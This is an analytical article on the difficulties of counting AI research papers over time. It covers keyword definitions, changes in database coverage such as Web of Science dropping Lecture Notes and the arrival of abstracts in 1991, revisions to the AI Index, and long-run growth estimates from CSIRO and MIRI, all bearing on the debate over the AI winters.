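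Some recent studies combine a keyword search with a model that filters the results. In *An ensemble approach for research article classification*, Lu et al. (2024) used a classifier to sort candidates from a broad keyword search. The classifier reached 92 percent precision and 97 percent recall on 4,000 articles they had labelled by hand. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) describes using a language model to remove false positives from a keyword search. Such filters improve precision but can't recover papers that the search missed, which is the bigger worry for old papers with unfamiliar vocabulary.

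Analysts also have to decide whether using AI counts as AI research. A hospital team that runs a standard neural network on X-rays is doing research with AI, while someone who designs a new kind of network is doing research on AI. Bianchini and colleagues used a language model to separate the two, but most keyword counts include both. The AI winters concern research on AI, so if applications make up a growing share of papers, a combined count will overstate the growth of that research and might even hide a period when it shrank.

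### Two phrase lists

The best-known keyword list comes from *Identifying and measuring developments in artificial intelligence*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). OECD analysts started with papers classified as AI in the Scopus database, used text mining to extract candidate phrases, and had a panel of experts from business and universities check them. The final list has 214 phrases.

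In *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences*, Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) used the OECD's list of 214 phrases to count papers back to 1960. They also compared it with the list by Liu and colleagues. Of the OECD's phrases, 25 had an exact match in the other list, 76 had a possible match, and 113, more than half, had none.

The number somewhat overstates the practical difference, because a paper needs only one matching phrase to count, and one with an unmatched phrase may well contain a matched one too. Hajkowicz and colleagues attribute the gap to the OECD's fuller coverage of subfields such as pattern recognition and computer vision, which account for a large share of AI publishing. For much of the field's history, many people who worked on pattern recognition didn't think of themselves as doing AI.

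### How the boundary moved

Neural networks were part of AI at the start. The funding proposal for the Dartmouth workshop listed "neuron nets" as a topic, according to Haigh's column *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. By the 1980s they had disappeared from AI textbooks. They returned in the mid-1990s, when a new standard textbook gave them one of its 27 chapters. Until recently, though, people were more likely to promote them as machine learning than as AI.

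Researchers kept working on neural networks while the field was separate from AI. In a 1993 history quoted by Galanos, Daniel Crevier reported that they had their own conferences, journals and technical dialect, and that many considered their field a new science. Some wanted this separation, as the dispute over early neural networks had put specialists off the AI label. The 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet, the image collection behind the breakthrough of deep learning, still didn't use the label. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

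Pattern recognition was even more independent of AI. Haigh cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who argues that it was a largely distinct research community from the beginning. Many of its members worked in engineering schools. If Mendon-Plasek is right, an analyst who adds pattern recognition papers from 1970 to the AI count is including work from a neighbouring field. That is harder to defend than restoring neural network papers, because neural networks were once considered part of AI and were later excluded.

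In the 1970s, whether speech recognition counted as AI depended on who was doing it. ARPA ran its speech programme as AI. At IBM, a group under Fred Jelinek was training statistical models on large amounts of text instead of writing down rules of language, and nobody at the company thought of this as AI. Yet statistical methods became mainstream in language research by about 1992, and today's language models also learn from large amounts of text.

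Other work stopped being called AI during the second winter. In the 1980s, "expert system" could mean almost any program that used coded rules to automate a complex process. In the 1990s, companies sold the same basic idea as business logic. Galanos describes a similar change at DARPA, where a 1989 plan to extend the Strategic Computing Initiative replaced the goal of "machine intelligence" with "software". Drew McDermott had jokingly predicted at the 1984 panel that everybody would hurriedly rename their projects.

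But these are examples, and neither historian counts how many papers changed labels. Business logic was mainly a commercial product, and companies that rename a product don't necessarily publish anything about it. Haigh has also seen no evidence that many established AI professors moved to other areas of computer science. Renaming happened, but we don't know how much of any fall in AI papers it explains.

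### Two rules and an invented example

An analyst can count the papers that fit today's definition of AI, or the papers that people called AI at the time of publication. The table applies both rules to the same set of hypothetical papers.

| Papers | 1986 | 1990 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based systems, labelled AI | 500 | 350 | 200 |
| Rule-based systems, labelled business logic | 0 | 150 | 250 |
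| Other work labelled AI | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Neural networks and pattern recognition, not labelled AI | 300 | 450 | 700 |
| Total by the label of the time | 700 | 550 | 400 |
| Total by today's definition | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,350 |

The first analyst, using the label of the time, finds that AI shrank by 43 percent in eight years, while the second, using today's definition, finds that it grew by 35 percent. Both calculations are correct. The first analyst counts 300 fewer papers in 1994, but 250 of those are missing only because the same sort of work went by a new name. The other 50 reflect a real decline in rule-based systems. The growth that the second analyst finds comes entirely from neural networks and pattern recognition, which in this example nobody called AI at the time.

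A real keyword list would probably produce a third result. Few lists include "business logic", so the search would miss those papers but find the ones on neural networks. The totals would be 1,000, 1,000 and 1,100, showing a pause followed by slow growth.

Something similar happened with real papers when Cheng and Schintler (2026), in *When AI Classifies*, tried five methods of finding AI research in public administration. One method searched titles, abstracts and authors' keywords in Web of Science and found 959 publications, with very rapid growth from about 2023. Another used the concepts that a program assigns to every paper in OpenAlex, a large free database, and found 494, which had appeared at a nearly constant rate since 1980. Only two of the publications with a standard identifier were in both sets.

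In this case, counting papers by their authors' own words suggests a sudden boom, while counting them by labels that a program added later suggests decades of steady work. The second count may be less reliable. Its most common sources include a technical journal on pattern analysis, so some of the papers it includes may have little to do with public administration. Cheng and Schintler warn against treating either curve as the field's real history.

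### The case for each rule

Today's definition of AI suits people who want to know how the knowledge behind current AI built up. Backpropagation contributed to that knowledge whatever its inventors called it, and a forecaster who left it out would miss the most important work of the period. The definition also stays the same for every year counted, whereas authors choose labels partly to please funders and so have a reason to avoid the word "AI" when it is out of fashion and use it when it returns.

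Today's definition of AI comes from the approaches that succeeded. Neural networks are central to it because they grew, so a count built around them can be expected to go up. Approaches that failed tend to drop out of the vocabulary, and leaving them out will make almost any history look continuous. In the mid-1990s, for instance, some people regarded artificial life, the simulation of evolving and reproducing organisms, as one of the three main approaches to AI. It later faded as a field, and neither CSET's keywords nor the 203 used by Bianchini and colleagues include it.

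Counting only the papers that were called AI when they were published suits people who want to know how the AI winters affected the field. Funders cut programmes called AI, so an analyst who wants to know whether the cuts reduced research has to look at the people who depended on that money. Engineers working on pattern recognition with other funding didn't depend on it, so rising output in their field can't show that AI laboratories survived the cuts.

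Counting papers by label has the opposite bias. Researchers use the label more freely when it is fashionable and avoid it when it isn't, even if their work continues, so theaggregate count exaggerates both the rise and the fall. This bias can also persist after an AI winter ends. A count by label would have left out much of machine learning until well into the 2010s, then shown a sudden surge as researchers returned to the name.

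An analyst could get around the problem by tracking researchers instead of terms. This would mean listing everyone who published in AI journals or at AI conferences in 1985 and counting all their later papers, whether or not those papers were labeled AI. The decline was mostly renaming if these researchers kept publishing on similar problems under other labels, and real if they stopped publishing or changed subject. This method requires reliable author records. It would also miss students who never entered the field for lack of funding, so the analyst would need to count newcomers separately.

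Where only word-based counts exist, their biases help us interpret them. Counting by label exaggerates busts, so if the number of papers labelled AI kept rising through a winter, that is strong evidence that research didn't collapse. Today's definition tends to hide busts, so a fall in that count would be strong evidence of a collapse. If the count by label fell while the count under today's definition grew, as in the invented example, that would be expected under both accounts and doesn't help us choose between them.

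## Changes in what the databases record

A search can only find papers that are in the database, however well the analyst defines AI. The organisations that run the databases keep adding and dropping publications, which can make a count rise or fall even when the amount of research hasn't changed.

*Do PageRank-based author rankings outperform simple citation counts?* (Fiala, Šubelj and colleagues, 2015) contains a large example of such a change. The paper uses Web of Science records, downloaded in 2013, for three branches of computer science, including AI. The number of AI papers in these records grew from a few dozen a year in the 1960s to almost 17,000 in 2006, then dropped sharply. The drop could be read as a third AI winter, which would fit Hendler's 2008 warning well.

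Fiala and colleagues thought shrinking government budgets around the financial crisis might explain part of the fall, but they mainly blamed a change in indexing. Web of Science's main science index no longer included "Lecture Notes", a group of book series in which Springer publishes conference papers. The other two branches, software engineering and theory, also declined after 2006, as one would expect if the cause lay in the database and not in AI.

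### The Lecture Notes series

Researchers in most sciences publish mainly in journals, but computer scientists often publish only at conferences. Rahm's *Comparing the Scientific Impact of Conference and Journal Publications in Computer Science* points out this habit and notes that many of the conferences are missing from the commercial databases. Conference papers come out in volumes called proceedings, and a great many are in Springer's *Lecture Notes in Computer Science* and *Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence*.

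In early 2007 someone named Jinjun asked an online group whether the computer science series had really left the index. An explanation in the thread from Springer's side was that Thomson, which then owned Web of Science, had decided that the series wasn't strictly a journal. In 2005 the series had published far more than two thirds of all the articles in the 71 journals that Thomson listed under "theory and methods", so dropping it could remove most of that subject category.

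Springer told the blogger flmanea that the phase-out had begun in October 2006 (*lecture notes in computer science*, 2007). The phase-out also included the AI series, which *Impact Factor of Computer Science Journals 2006* lists among the titles missing from Thomson's citation report for 2006.

Thomson moved the papers to a separate list of proceedings. Bar-Ilan reports in *Web of Science with the Conference Proceedings Citation Indexes* that Thomson added proceedings indexes to Web of Science itself in September 2008. Two analysts who both searched Web of Science may therefore have searched different collections, depending on the date and their universities' subscriptions.

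*Computer Science Papers in Web of Science* (Fiala and Tutoky, 2017) counts 1.9 million computer science papers published from 1945 to 2014. The count includes the proceedings index, but the change is still visible in it. Before 2007, papers in the two series were labelled as both journal articles and proceedings papers, and afterwards only as proceedings papers. The number of journal articles fell 38 percent, from 46,332 in 2005 to 28,604 in 2007, and in 2014 it was still slightly below its old peak.

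The number of proceedings papers kept rising until 2007, when it reached 100,071, but fell to 59,384 by 2011. Fiala and Tutoky couldn't fully explain this second fall. Many conferences that were in the database before 2010 were missing for 2010 and 2011. The researchers doubted that anyone had left them out on purpose, and wondered whether the economic crisis had stopped the conferences from taking place. An accidental gap in the database would fit the figures just as well, without requiring so many conferences to have paused for two years and then resumed.

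The two studies also found very different numbers of AI papers. Fiala and colleagues found 179,510 from the years up to 2013. In Fiala and Tutoky's data, which run up to 2014, nearly 32 percent of papers, or about 610,000, were on AI. One extra year can't account for the gap, so most of the additional papers are probably conference papers.

Proceedings papers first appear in Fiala and Tutoky's data in 1989, two years into the second AI winter. In a count of everything in Web of Science, the added papers could hide a real fall in research.

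### The false boom of 1991

A database can also change what it records about each paper. Fosso Wamba and colleagues searched Web of Science for "artificial intelligence" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and found that the number of AI publications at least doubled in 1991. All the usual dates for the second AI winter include that year, so the result looks like strong evidence against the boom-and-bust account.

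In *Caveats for the use of Web of Science Core Collection*, Liu (2021) traced most of the jump to missing abstracts. Before 1990, Web of Science did not systematically collect abstracts from publishers, so a search of those years covers little more than titles. In the main science index, 0.5 percent of records from 1989 have an abstract, compared with 7.7 percent from 1990 and 66.0 percent from 1991. For research articles and reviews alone, the share rose from 9.7 percent in 1990 to 82.1 percent in 1991.

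Suppose, for example, that 30 percent of AI papers have the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the title and another 30 percent have it only in the abstract. A search of titles and abstracts finds about 33 percent of all AI papers when the database has abstracts for 9.7 percent of papers, and about 55 percent when it has abstracts for 82.1 percent. The count rises by 66 percent in a single year even if researchers publish the same number of AI papers as before.

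Changes in what databases record had already misled researchers in other fields. Geiger (2010), in *Perils of Keyword-Based Bibliometrics*, searched for a wide range of unrelated topics and found that the number of papers on each jumped by between 140 and 330 percent in the same year after 1990, then levelled off. Geiger had first noticed a 300 percent increase in papers on enzymes while studying the history of a program for simulating molecules, and the Human Genome Project had seemed a possible cause. Historians and sociologists writing about nanotechnology, oceanography and mental health had found similar surges and linked them to events between 1988 and 1990.

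Geiger blamed KeyWords Plus, extra search terms that the database's owner began generating in 1990 from the titles of the papers each article cites. Liu's figures suggest several causes, since abstracts, authors' keywords and KeyWords Plus all became much more common in 1991.

This kind of search is safer for the years before 1990. Only 4,810 of the 6.32 million science records from 1900 to 1974 have an abstract, as do only about 8,000 of the 9.15 million from 1975 to 1989. A search of those years misses many papers, but for much the same reason every year, so the arrival of abstracts can't create or hide a dip in the 1970s, though it can easily hide one after 1987. Searching only titles in every year avoids the jump that abstracts cause, but misses most papers that mention AI only in the abstract.

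### Scopus, Microsoft Academic and arXiv

The publisher Elsevier launched Scopus in 2004. Its coverage was noticeably thinner before 1996, which led many researchers to use only data from 1996 onward. In 2015 Scopus added about 4 million older articles. Thelwall and Sud (2022) counted its journal articles by year in *Scopus 1900–2020* and no longer found a break at 1996, but they found a new one at 2004, after which the number of articles grew faster. Web of Science has no such break, so the one in Scopus probably reflects how the database expanded rather than how much scientists published.

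The same Scopus search can therefore give a different history of AI depending on whether it was run before or after the 2015 update. A search run in 2014 might have shown a surge in 1996, during the second AI winter by its longer dating, that no longer appeared when the search was repeated in 2016.

Abstracts are a problem in Scopus too. The share of journal articles with an abstract of at least 500 characters rose from 1 percent in 1900 to 95 percent in 2020. The rise was gradual, so a search of abstracts would show some false growth over many years rather than an obvious jump in one. Thelwall and Sud warn that a topic's apparent growth may be partly an effect of better searches. They studied only journal articles, so their results are a weak guide to how Scopus covers conference papers, where much AI research appears.

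Microsoft's academic database, Microsoft Academic Graph, covered far more publications than Scopus. Microsoft closed it at the end of 2021. A non-profit organisation built its replacement, OpenAlex, partly from Microsoft's data. Analysts who had used Microsoft's data for a yearly series had to continue it with another database. If the new database includes 10 percent more papers, the count rises by 10 percent in the year of the switch even if the number of papers published stays the same.

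The usual way to join counts from two databases is to count several years in both and scale the older series by the ratio between the two counts. This works if the ratio is stable. If the new database covers conference papers better, and conference papers are a growing share of publications, the ratio will change from year to year and the combined series will have the wrong slope.

ArXiv has the shortest history of these sources. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, downloaded the abstract of every paper in its AI section up to November 2018. The section begins in 1993, and Hao notes that each year's papers are only a fraction of the work done in the field. When their number rises, more people may be doing AI research, or more of them may be posting it online. The data suit Hao's purpose of seeing which methods researchers wrote about, but they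 can't show whether research shrank in either winter. They could also mislead, because the section opened in the year when many accounts say the second winter ended.

### Four editions of one index

Published series can change just as much as the databases behind them. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports the number of AI papers in its annual AI Index. The figures used here come from four editions, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, *AI Index Report 2025* and *AI Index Report 2026*, and from *Research and Development* (2025), the online summary of the 2025 edition.

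| Edition | Source of the counts | Languages | First year | Last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CSET | English and Chinese | 200,000 (2010) | almost 500,000 (2021) |
| 2024 | CSET, with new methods and sources | English and Chinese | 88,000 (2010) | 242,000 (2022) |
| 2025 | OpenAlex, computer science only | English | 102,000 (2013) | 242,000 (2023) |
| 2026 | OpenAlex, computer science only | English | 102,000 (2013) | 258,000 (2024) |

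No single edition shows the number of AI publications halving in 2022 or staying flat the following year, but a series built from the latest figure in each edition would show both.

The biggest revision came between the first two editions. CSET changed both its data sources and its way of identifying AI papers, and the count for 2010 fell by more than half. A footnote in the 2024 edition says the numbers "differ slightly" from the previous year's, which greatly understates the change. In 2025 the AI Index team switched to OpenAlex, counted only English-language papers with a computer science label, and used a program to identify those about AI. The team kept this approach in 2026, and the counts for 2013 and 2023 barely changed.

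The growth rates agree much more closely than the totals. The first and last figures in each of the four editions give growth of about 9 percent a year. This agreement supports estimates of how fast AI publishing grew over the 2010s. It is less helpful for counts that reach back to the AI winters, because all four series start after 2009, when databases already recorded abstracts for most papers.

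The website Our World in Data also publishes a yearly count of AI papers, and its language coverage changed in the opposite direction. An earlier version, *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence*, covered only papers in English. The October 2025 version, *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025), uses CSET's counts of papers in English and Chinese from 2015 to 2023. Joining the two series would make the added Chinese-language papers look like growth. Adding up the country counts in the new data would also overstate the total, because a paper with authors in the United States and Japan counts once for each country.

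Chinese-language papers make up very little of most databases. More than 99 percent of the computer science papers that Fiala and Tutoky studied in Web of Science are in English. *Navigating the AI Timeline* reports that about 96.5 percent of 2.16 million AI papers in Scopus are in English. This could affect the trend in publication counts as well as the total. If researchers in Beijing switch from Chinese journals to international ones, an English-language count goes up even though they publish no more than before.

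### Unfinished years

The last year in a series often looks like the start of a decline because some of its papers haven't reached the database yet. Sekaki, Ziane and Khazzar (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Management Studies (2021–2025)*, searched Scopus for papers about AI and management and found about 750 for 2021, more than 2,000 for 2024 and fewer than 500 for 2025. They call the drop in 2025 a sharp decline and suggest that research priorities may have shifted, or that the field may be consolidating after rapid growth.

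Their article came out in 2025, so they can't have counted the whole year. At a steady 2,000 papers a year, researchers would publish about 500 every three months. A search in the spring of 2025 could therefore have produced the same figure even if publication had not declined.

A drop reported by a Canadian project is harder to explain. Future Jobs Canada, at the University of Toronto, counted papers on AI and data science in Engineering Village, a service that searches twelve engineering databases. The count grew by 22.1 percent in 2019 and fell by 3.7 percent in 2020. The researchers attributed the drop to the COVID-19 pandemic and confirmed the trend by searching Web of Science.

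The pandemic may really have reduced the number of papers, since many organisers cancelled or postponed conferences in 2020. But late indexing would produce the same pattern. Fiala and Tutoky say that Web of Science can take a few years to add proceedings, so a search soon after the end of 2020 would have missed part of that year's output. The second database doesn't settle the question, because both could have been late. The Canadian researchers avoided using patents to study AI because of a similar delay, since applications become searchable only months after filing.

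Later figures show that any decline in conference papers was short. Stanford HAI's 2024 edition gives 22,727 AI conference papers for 2020, 31,629 for 2021 and 41,174 for 2022. Postponed conferences would also produce a rebound like this, so it doesn't show that the 2020 fall was an indexing error. The best check would be to repeat the original search of Engineering Village. If the 2020 count is now much higher, late indexing explains at least part of the fall.

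The AI Index has had the same problem with recent years. Its 2024 edition stops at 2022 because of a significant lag in the data. It shows total publications growing by only 1.1 percent that year, while journal papers grew by 4.5 percent and conference papers by 30.2 percent. These figures needn't add up, because one paper can count under several types, but the mismatch is a good reason not to read much into the 1.1 percent. The team chose to stop at 2023 in the 2025 edition.

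Counts by type of publication can take even longer to settle. Researchers often post a paper on arXiv first and publish it at a conference later. Until someone updates the record, the paper counts as an arXiv posting, which makes the conference share look too low. Stanford HAI gives this warning in its 2026 edition about the 2024 figures, which show conferences accounting for 23.8 percent of AI papers, down from 36.6 percent in 2013.

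### Ways to correct for the database

Using a fixed panel, the same list of venues every year, keeps new journals and conferences from inflating a count. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. It uses DBLP for its coverage of computer science conferences and OpenAlex for details of each paper. Its purpose was to compare branches of AI, not to identify winters, but the same method would have avoided the false fall of 2007, provided the database covered every venue throughout.

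Like today's definition of AI, though, a panel of today's leading conferences over-represents the parts of the field that grew. A panel chosen in 1985 would under-represent them, because researchers later moved to venues that didn't exist then. The count may also rise simply because organisers lengthen the programme and accept more papers. The early 1970s had too few specialised AI venues to make a useful panel.

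Dividing AI papers by all papers in the same database cancels out any change that affects both equally. But the removal of Lecture Notes affected computer science much more than biology, so AI would have appeared to shrink as a share of all science. Within computer science, theory may have lost a larger fraction of its papers than AI did, in which case AI's share could have risen while its count fell.

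Checking a second database is often the quickest way to expose a false break. Springer told flmanea that DBLP and Scopus still listed the Lecture Notes series, so a search of either in 2008 would have cast doubt on the fall in Web of Science. But databases aren't fully independent, so two can agree because they have the same gap. OpenAlex started with data from Microsoft, and publishers supply many of the same records to every database.

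Geiger's comparison with unrelated subjects needs only one database. It works poorly for changes in coverage that affect only computer science, such as the loss of Lecture Notes, so at least some of the comparison subjects should come from other parts of computing.

For recent years, the only real remedy is to wait. Leaving out the last two or three years avoids most false declines, but those years matter most to anyone trying to tell whether a new winter has begun. Counts for older years can change too, since the 4 million articles that Scopus added in 2015 were all at least nineteen years old. Analysts should therefore report the date of their search and keep a copy of the records, so that others can tell whether a later difference comes from the method or the database.

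## Long-run growth in AI papers, in totals and in shares

Most counts of AI papers start too late to cover either AI winter, but two go back to the 1960s. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, searched for AI phrases in papers from 1960 to 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, used Microsoft's subject headings to count AI papers from 1965 to 2010. In both series, AI grew much faster than science as a whole. The two series conflict on whether AI's share of computer science also grew.

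### The CSIRO count

Hajkowicz and colleagues searched The Lens, an open database that combines records from Microsoft's academic database, the medical index PubMed and other sources. It had 224 million scholarly records for 1960 to 2021, of which 137 million were peer-reviewed books, book chapters, journal articles or conference papers. About 3.1 million of these contained at least one of the OECD's 214 AI phrases in their title, abstract or keywords.

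In 1960, AI papers made up 0.02 percent of all papers. The share stayed below 1 percent until 1995, reached 3 percent by 2017, and rose to 5.3 percent over 2017–2021. The number of AI papers grew by an average of 26 percent a year in the last five years and 17 percent a year before that.

Hajkowicz and colleagues also point out that more than half of the AI papers date from the last five years, and they cite the size of the recent surge as one reason to doubt that another winter is imminent. But steady growth would produce about the same proportion. If a field has always grown by 17 percent a year, 54 percent of its papers are less than five years old in any given year. The rise in the growth rate is better evidence of a surge.

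If the 17 percent figure is a plain average of the yearly rates, it overstates long-run growth, because the counts for the early years were small and probably varied widely from year to year. For example, a count that rises by 50 percent one year and falls by 20 percent the next has a plain average growth rate of 15 percent, but its compound growth rate is only about 9.5 percent a year.

### How AI spread to other fields

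The CSIRO researchers sorted papers into 333 fields of research. Forty-eight of these fields (14 percent) had at least one AI paper in 1960. More than half did by 1972, more than 80 percent by 1986, and more than 98 percent by the end of the series.

To measure how evenly AI papers were spread, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth. It is 0 if every field has the same number of AI papers and close to 1 if one field has them all. Put the n fields in order, from the fewest AI papers to the most, and let x_i be the number in field i. Then

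G = Σ (2i − n − 1) x_i / (n Σ x_i)

Suppose four fields have 0, 10, 20 and 70 papers. The numerator is (−3 × 0) + (−1 × 10) + (1 × 20) + (3 × 70) = 220 and the denominator is 4 × 100 = 400, so G is 220 / 400 = 0.55.

For AI, the coefficient fell from 0.91 in 1960 to 0.72 in 1980. Hajkowicz and colleagues date the spread beyond computer science to the 1970s, which places much of that spread in the supposed first winter. Since 1980 the coefficient has stayed between 0.71 and 0.76, partly because computer scientists increased their AI output faster than researchers in other fields did.

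Part of the early fall in the coefficient may reflect the growing number of papers. Even if the 48 fields with AI papers in 1960 had shared them equally, the coefficient would still have been 0.86, because the other 285 fields had none. As the total grows, more fields get at least one match, even if only by accident. If one paper in 1,000 contains an AI phrase by accident, a field with 2,000 papers a year will probably have a match. These figures are therefore good evidence that AI vocabulary was appearing in more fields, but weaker evidence that AI research was spreading to them.

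### The MIRI count

In January 2014, Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick published what they called a "quick and dirty" investigation of the size of the AI field. They counted papers using Microsoft Academic Search, an early version of Microsoft's academic database. The number of papers listed under AI at least doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995, then grew by about 50 percent every five years until 2010. They found a similar trend for papers listed under machine learning and pattern recognition.

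As annual rates, these are

2^(1/5) − 1 = 0.149

1.5^(1/5) − 1 = 0.084

AI papers therefore grew by at least 15 percent a year for thirty years, and then by about 8 percent a year for another fifteen.

The thirty years of faster growth include both winters as most commonly dated, 1974–80 and 1987–93. The slowdown came after 1995, eight years after the market for Lisp machines collapsed, which is longer than the two to four years by which papers usually trail funding. The slowdown fits better with accounts that extend the second winter to 2000, but growth stayed slow for a decade after that.

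Five-year figures can hide a shorter dip, but here that would have required unusually fast growth in the other years. If output had been flat for two of the five years, it would have had to grow by 26 percent in each of the other three to double.

### Subtracting the growth of science

A field's output can rise while its share of science falls, so AI's growth has to be compared with the growth of science as a whole.

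*Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (Price, 1951) was an early attempt to measure this background growth. Price counted abstracts of physics papers published since 1900 and mathematics papers on determinants and matrices published since the late seventeenth century. The number of these mathematics papers doubled every 11.8 years until about 1880. Price concluded that a doubling every ten or eleven years was typical, which is growth of 6.5 to 7.2 percent a year. Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, quotes a wider range of 10 to 15 years from Price's 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*.

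The rate also depends on how good a paper has to be to count. Muehlhauser and Sinick quote a summary of another Price book, published in 1961, that gives a doubling time of about 15 years in general, 20 years for measures of higher-quality science and 10 years for lower-quality science. A database that admits almost everything should therefore grow faster than a selective one.

Bornmann and colleagues estimate that scientific publications have grown 5.08 percent a year since 1952, doubling every 14 years. Their rate for the physical and technical sciences, which include computer science, is slightly higher, at 5.51 percent. An earlier study by two of the same researchers, using only Web of Science, found growth of 2.96 percent a year from 1980 to 2012.

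To find how fast AI's share of science grew, divide one growth factor by the other:

growth of share = (1 + growth of AI papers) / (1 + growth of all papers) − 1

Subtracting the two percentages gives nearly the same answer when both are small. The table uses 5.08 percent for science throughout.

| Series | Period | Growth of AI papers per year | Growth of AI's share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser and Sinick | 1965–1995 | at least 15% | at least 9% |
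| Muehlhauser and Sinick | 1995–2010 | 8% | 3% |
| Hajkowicz and colleagues | 1960–2016 | 17% | 11% |
| Hajkowicz and colleagues | 2017–2021 | 26% | 20% |

AI papers grew faster than science as a whole in every period. This would still be true if science had grown by 7.2 percent a year, the fastest of Price's rates, although the difference after 1995 would shrink to about 1 percent a year.

The shares that Hajkowicz and colleagues report provide a check that doesn't depend on an outside estimate. AI's share rose from 0.02 percent in 1960 to 1 percent in 1995, growing about 12 percent a year, and then to 3 percent in 2017, growing only about 5 percent a year. So the CSIRO average of 17 percent hides a slowdown in the mid-1990s, much like the one in the MIRI series. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both series rely on Microsoft's data and a change in its coverage could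 have affected both.

Dividing by all papers doesn't correct for missing abstracts. As databases add abstracts, a phrase search finds more AI papers while the total number of papers stays the same, so AI's share rises.

Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil & Water?*, avoided this by counting only papers that had an English abstract, about 77 million of them from 1985 to 2022. By their count, the percentage of papers that engaged with AI rose by 1,293 percent, or about 7 percent a year, to nearly 9 percent in 2022. Missing abstracts therefore can't explain the whole increase. However, their keywords describe AI as people now understand it, which will have made the early share look smaller.

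A series by Castro-Torres and colleagues is less even. They measured the percentage of papers using AI methods among those whose abstracts described any method. In the physical sciences and engineering, this percentage peaked in the late 1960s, and sustained growth began only in the late 1980s. They consider the pattern consistent with successive AI winters and springs.

The early peak supports the idea of a first winter, and in the CSIRO figures AI's share of computer science also fell between 1970 and 1980. But databases have very few abstracts from the 1960s, so the peak may reflect a small number of papers. Human coders also checked the language model's classifications only for papers from 2012 onwards. The series is evidence against a second winter, since sustained growth started at about the time that winter supposedly did.

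### AI's share of computer science

AI may have gained on the rest of science only because computer science did, as the MIRI figures suggest for the years after 1990. In each five-year period from 1990 to 2010, about 10 percent of the computer science papers in Microsoft's database were listed under AI. Adding the headings for language and speech, machine learning and pattern recognition, and computer vision raised the share to about 20 percent, which was just as steady.

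If AI's share of computer science was steady, the two were growing at the same rate, so AI's slower growth after 1995 would not mean that it was shrinking relative to other kinds of computing.

Muehlhauser and Sinick found similar proportions in other measures. AI accounted for 8 percent of computer science journals, 10 percent of the leading conferences, and 6 of the 46 Turing Awards, the highest honour in computing. They also estimated that AI received 9 percent of the US National Science Foundation's computer science funding in 2011, assuming that three programmes split one budget equally. These figures support the estimate that AI's share was about a tenth, but not the claim that it stayed the same for twenty years.

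Hajkowicz and colleagues found that AI's share of computer science more than doubled over the same period.

| What counts as AI | Early share of computer science | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI heading | about 10% (1990–95) | about 10% (2005–10) |
| The AI heading and three related headings | about 20% (1990–95) | about 20% (2005–10) |
| Any of the OECD's 214 phrases | 6.9% (1990) | 16.0% (2010) |

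The phrase search probably missed many papers in the earlier years. In 1990 it found a smaller share of papers than Microsoft listed under its AI heading alone, even though the OECD's phrases also cover pattern recognition and computer vision, which Microsoft listed separately. If the two databases held similar papers, at least three in ten of the papers under the AI heading contained none of the phrases in the text that The Lens had recorded.

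Some of these papers could have been missed because they had no abstract available, and others because their vocabulary was unfamiliar, since Duede and colleagues describe the vocabulary of symbolic AI as highly distinct from that of neural networks. Either way, the measured share would have risen as recall improved.

AI methods also spread to other parts of computing. A phrase search counts papers that use these methods but are not about AI, while a subject heading may classify them under another branch. Research on AI itself could therefore have grown at the same rate as the rest of computer science while more computer scientists in other areas used its methods. Price warned in 1951 that the boundaries of any field are "hazy and shifting", and the two counts use different boundaries for AI.

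The definitions of computer science also differ. The CSIRO researchers assigned papers to fields by the journal or series they appeared in. Microsoft used its own headings, which seem to have overlapped a good deal. AI and its three related headings together listed 21,802 organisations, almost twice as many as computer science as a whole, presumably because one university could appear under several. Papers could also appear under more than one heading, so Muehlhauser and Sinick were unsure whether 10 or 20 percent was the better figure.

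Low recall in 1990 and the later spread of AI methods could together explain most of the conflict. Neither series shows AI's share of computer science falling between 1990 and 2010. But the MIRI shares begin in 1990, three years into the supposed second winter, so they can't rule out a fall from a higher share at the peak of the expert systems boom.

### The latest figures

Stanford HAI counted roughly 258,000 AI papers for 2024, 6.3 percent more than in 2023. They made up 40.9 percent of the computer science papers in OpenAlex. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) put this share at 21.6 percent in 2013 and 41.8 percent in 2023. The number of AI papers reached a record in 2024, but AI's share of computer science papers fell by almost a percentage point because the rest of computer science grew faster.

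Together, the counts and shares imply that researchers published about 370,000 computer science papers outside AI in 2013 and about the same number in 2024. By these figures, AI accounts for all the growth in computer science papers over those eleven years. Some of that growth must be new research, but some probably comes from researchers in older lines of work who adopted AI methods or vocabulary.

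AI's growth relative to other fields depends heavily on the field chosen for comparison. *Reproducibility* (2025) gives counts from the Dimensions database, in which publications in information and computer science grew by 72 percent from 2019 to 2024, and those in biomedical and clinical research by 26 percent. A branch of computing that grew by 50 percent in those years would have shrunk as a share of computer science but grown relative to medicine. The paper treats the 72 percent as growth in AI publications, although the figure covers all of computing.

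For science as a whole, NCSES's *Discovery* (2026), a report from a US government statistics agency, counts 2.19 million papers in 2014 and 3.53 million in 2024. That is growth of 4.9 percent a year, very close to the long-run rate that Bornmann and colleagues found. Growth varies from year to year and was 1.5 percent in 2023 and 7.3 percent in 2024. These swings in the total can make AI's share of science jump or stall in a given year.

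AI's share of papers also depends on which countries publish them. China and India produced most of the growth in world output after 2014. Indian output almost tripled. In 2024, computer and information sciences made up 30 percent of Indian papers, compared with 14 percent of papers worldwide. As Indian researchers publish a larger part of the world's papers, AI's share is likely to rise even if no country devotes more of its own research to AI.

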